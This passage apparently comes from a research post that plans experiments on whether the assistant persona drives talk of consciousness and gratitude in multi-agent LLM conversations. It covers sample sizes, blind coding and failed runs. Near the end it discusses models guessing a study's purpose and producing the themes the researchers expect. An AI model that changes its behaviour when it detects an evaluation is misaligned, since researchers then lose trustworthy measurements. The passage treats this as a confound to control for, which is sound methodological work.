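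In result C, calling the speakers AIs produces some consciousness talk on any model, and the template nearly doubles it. This would mean that the theme comes from the corpus and the assistant persona makes it more common. Result C seems the most likely, because OLMo's base model could write AI characters when asked and its tuned version mostly spoke as an AI inside the template. If so, switching the tuned model from the template to a transcript would remove most of the added consciousness talk without needing a base model.

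Amplification needs a separate test because every cell contains a long conversation. To estimate b, the researcher can count mentions in many opening messages from each cell. To estimate the echo rate, a, the researcher can plant a message with a known number of mentions and count the mentions in the reply. If mentions of consciousness become less frequent after a planted remark among base-model tenants but more frequent among tuned ones, tuning has raised the echo rate.

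Comparing base and tuned models doesn't isolate the effect of the assistant persona, because tuning also makes replies less varied and probably more agreeable. A reader of *the void* suggested training a model to be Abraham Lincoln by rewarding whichever reply better fits what Lincoln wrote. That would apply assistant-style training to a character who isn't an AI. If four such Lincolns praised and thanked each other more and more but never asked whether they were conscious, the gratitude in assistant conversations would come from the training method and the talk of consciousness from the AI persona.

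### How many societies

The unit of analysis has to be the society, because every message becomes part of the context for later ones. Once one tenant asks whether any of them is really awake, the next twenty messages may all be about that. Suppose 30% of the variation between messages is variation between whole societies. The messages in a 200-message conversation then carry as much information as

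200 / (1 + 199 × 0.3) = 3.3

independent messages. A researcher who counts all 200 separately will find significant differences between cells that don't really differ.

Suppose the theme appears in 70% of societies in one cell and 35% in another. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of societies per cell is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.35 × 0.65) / (0.70 − 0.35)² = 28

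The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Twenty-eight is a minimum, since another standard version of the formula gives 31. Testing three themes and dividing the 5% among them raises the 28 to 38.

Combined explanations need more runs, because the researcher has to show that one difference is larger than another. If tuning raises the rate from 35% to 70% among AI agents but leaves it at 10% among tenants, detecting that contrast takes about 40 societies per cell, or 240 societies across six cells. With 200 messages of 40 tokens per society, the whole experiment is inexpensive to run because it generates less than two million tokens of output.

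These numbers apply to one pair of models. Forty societies run on Qwen provide a lot of evidence about Qwen but very little about Claude, so the whole experiment should be repeated on several model families.

### Coding the themes

The researcher should define each theme and set a threshold for it before running any simulations. For example, a society might count as having a consciousness theme if at least five of its last 50 messages discuss whether a speaker has experiences. Without a fixed rule, the researcher could easily label similar messages a religion in one set of transcripts and a running joke in another. Gratitude especially needs a threshold because real neighbors also thank each other. Their group chats can show how much is normal.

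Coders should not know which cell a transcript came from. The program can remove model names, headings and formatting, and replace "tenant" and "AI agent" with "member". Some speakers will still reveal the cell by mentioning their training data, so coders should also guess the cell for each transcript, and if they usually guess right, the coding wasn't blind.

A model can do the first round of ratings, but people should check them. In the DeepSeek experiment, the experimenter threw out Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings of whether the simulated assistants were well behaved after finding that some ratings were far off.

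Failed runs can look like a persona effect. Suppose 40% of base-model societies turn into code or loops before any theme can develop, and half of the rest discuss consciousness, for an overall rate of 30%. If a tuned model's societies never break down and also discuss consciousness half the time, their rate is 50%, and the 20-point gap is entirely due to the base model's failed runs. Researchers should report both the overall rate and the rate among intact societies, and decide beforehand what counts as intact.

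### Agents that guess the purpose

A tuned model that recognizes the experiment may produce the themes because it expects them. In *The PIMMUR Principles*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models can often identify what a social simulation is testing. They gave five models the instructions from 32 published studies and asked for the purpose of each. GPT-4o and Qwen-3 were right 53.1% of the time.

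PIMMUR stands for six requirements: distinct profiles, real interaction between agents, lasting memory, minimal control by the prompt, unawareness of the study's purpose, and realism, meaning comparison with human data. Only four of the 32 studies met all six, including the Smallville study. Zhou and colleagues reran five well-known experiments under these rules and often could not reproduce the published findings. For example, one original prompt had told agents to show confirmation bias, and the share that did so fell from 56.1% to 32.8% in the rerun. These figures are from the September 2025 version of the paper.

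Conversations between copies of Claude are vulnerable to both problems. Being told "You have complete freedom" in a conversation with another AI and no user is unusual, and suggests that someone is watching to see what happens. Many descriptions of the bliss state have also appeared on the web since 2025. A newer model may follow those descriptions, and so may a newer base model if the heading resembles them.

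Zhou and colleagues recommend asking a model before the experiment whether it can infer the study's purpose. This works for the tuned model, but a base model needs a document to complete, such as a description of the group chat that ends with "The researchers wanted to find out whether". The researcher can sample 50 endings and count those that mention consciousness or AI behavior. If the tuned model recognizes the study far more often than the base model does, a difference between their outputs could be due to that recognition as easily as to the assistant persona. Running the experiment under several headings, only some of which the models recognize, would help separate the two explanations.
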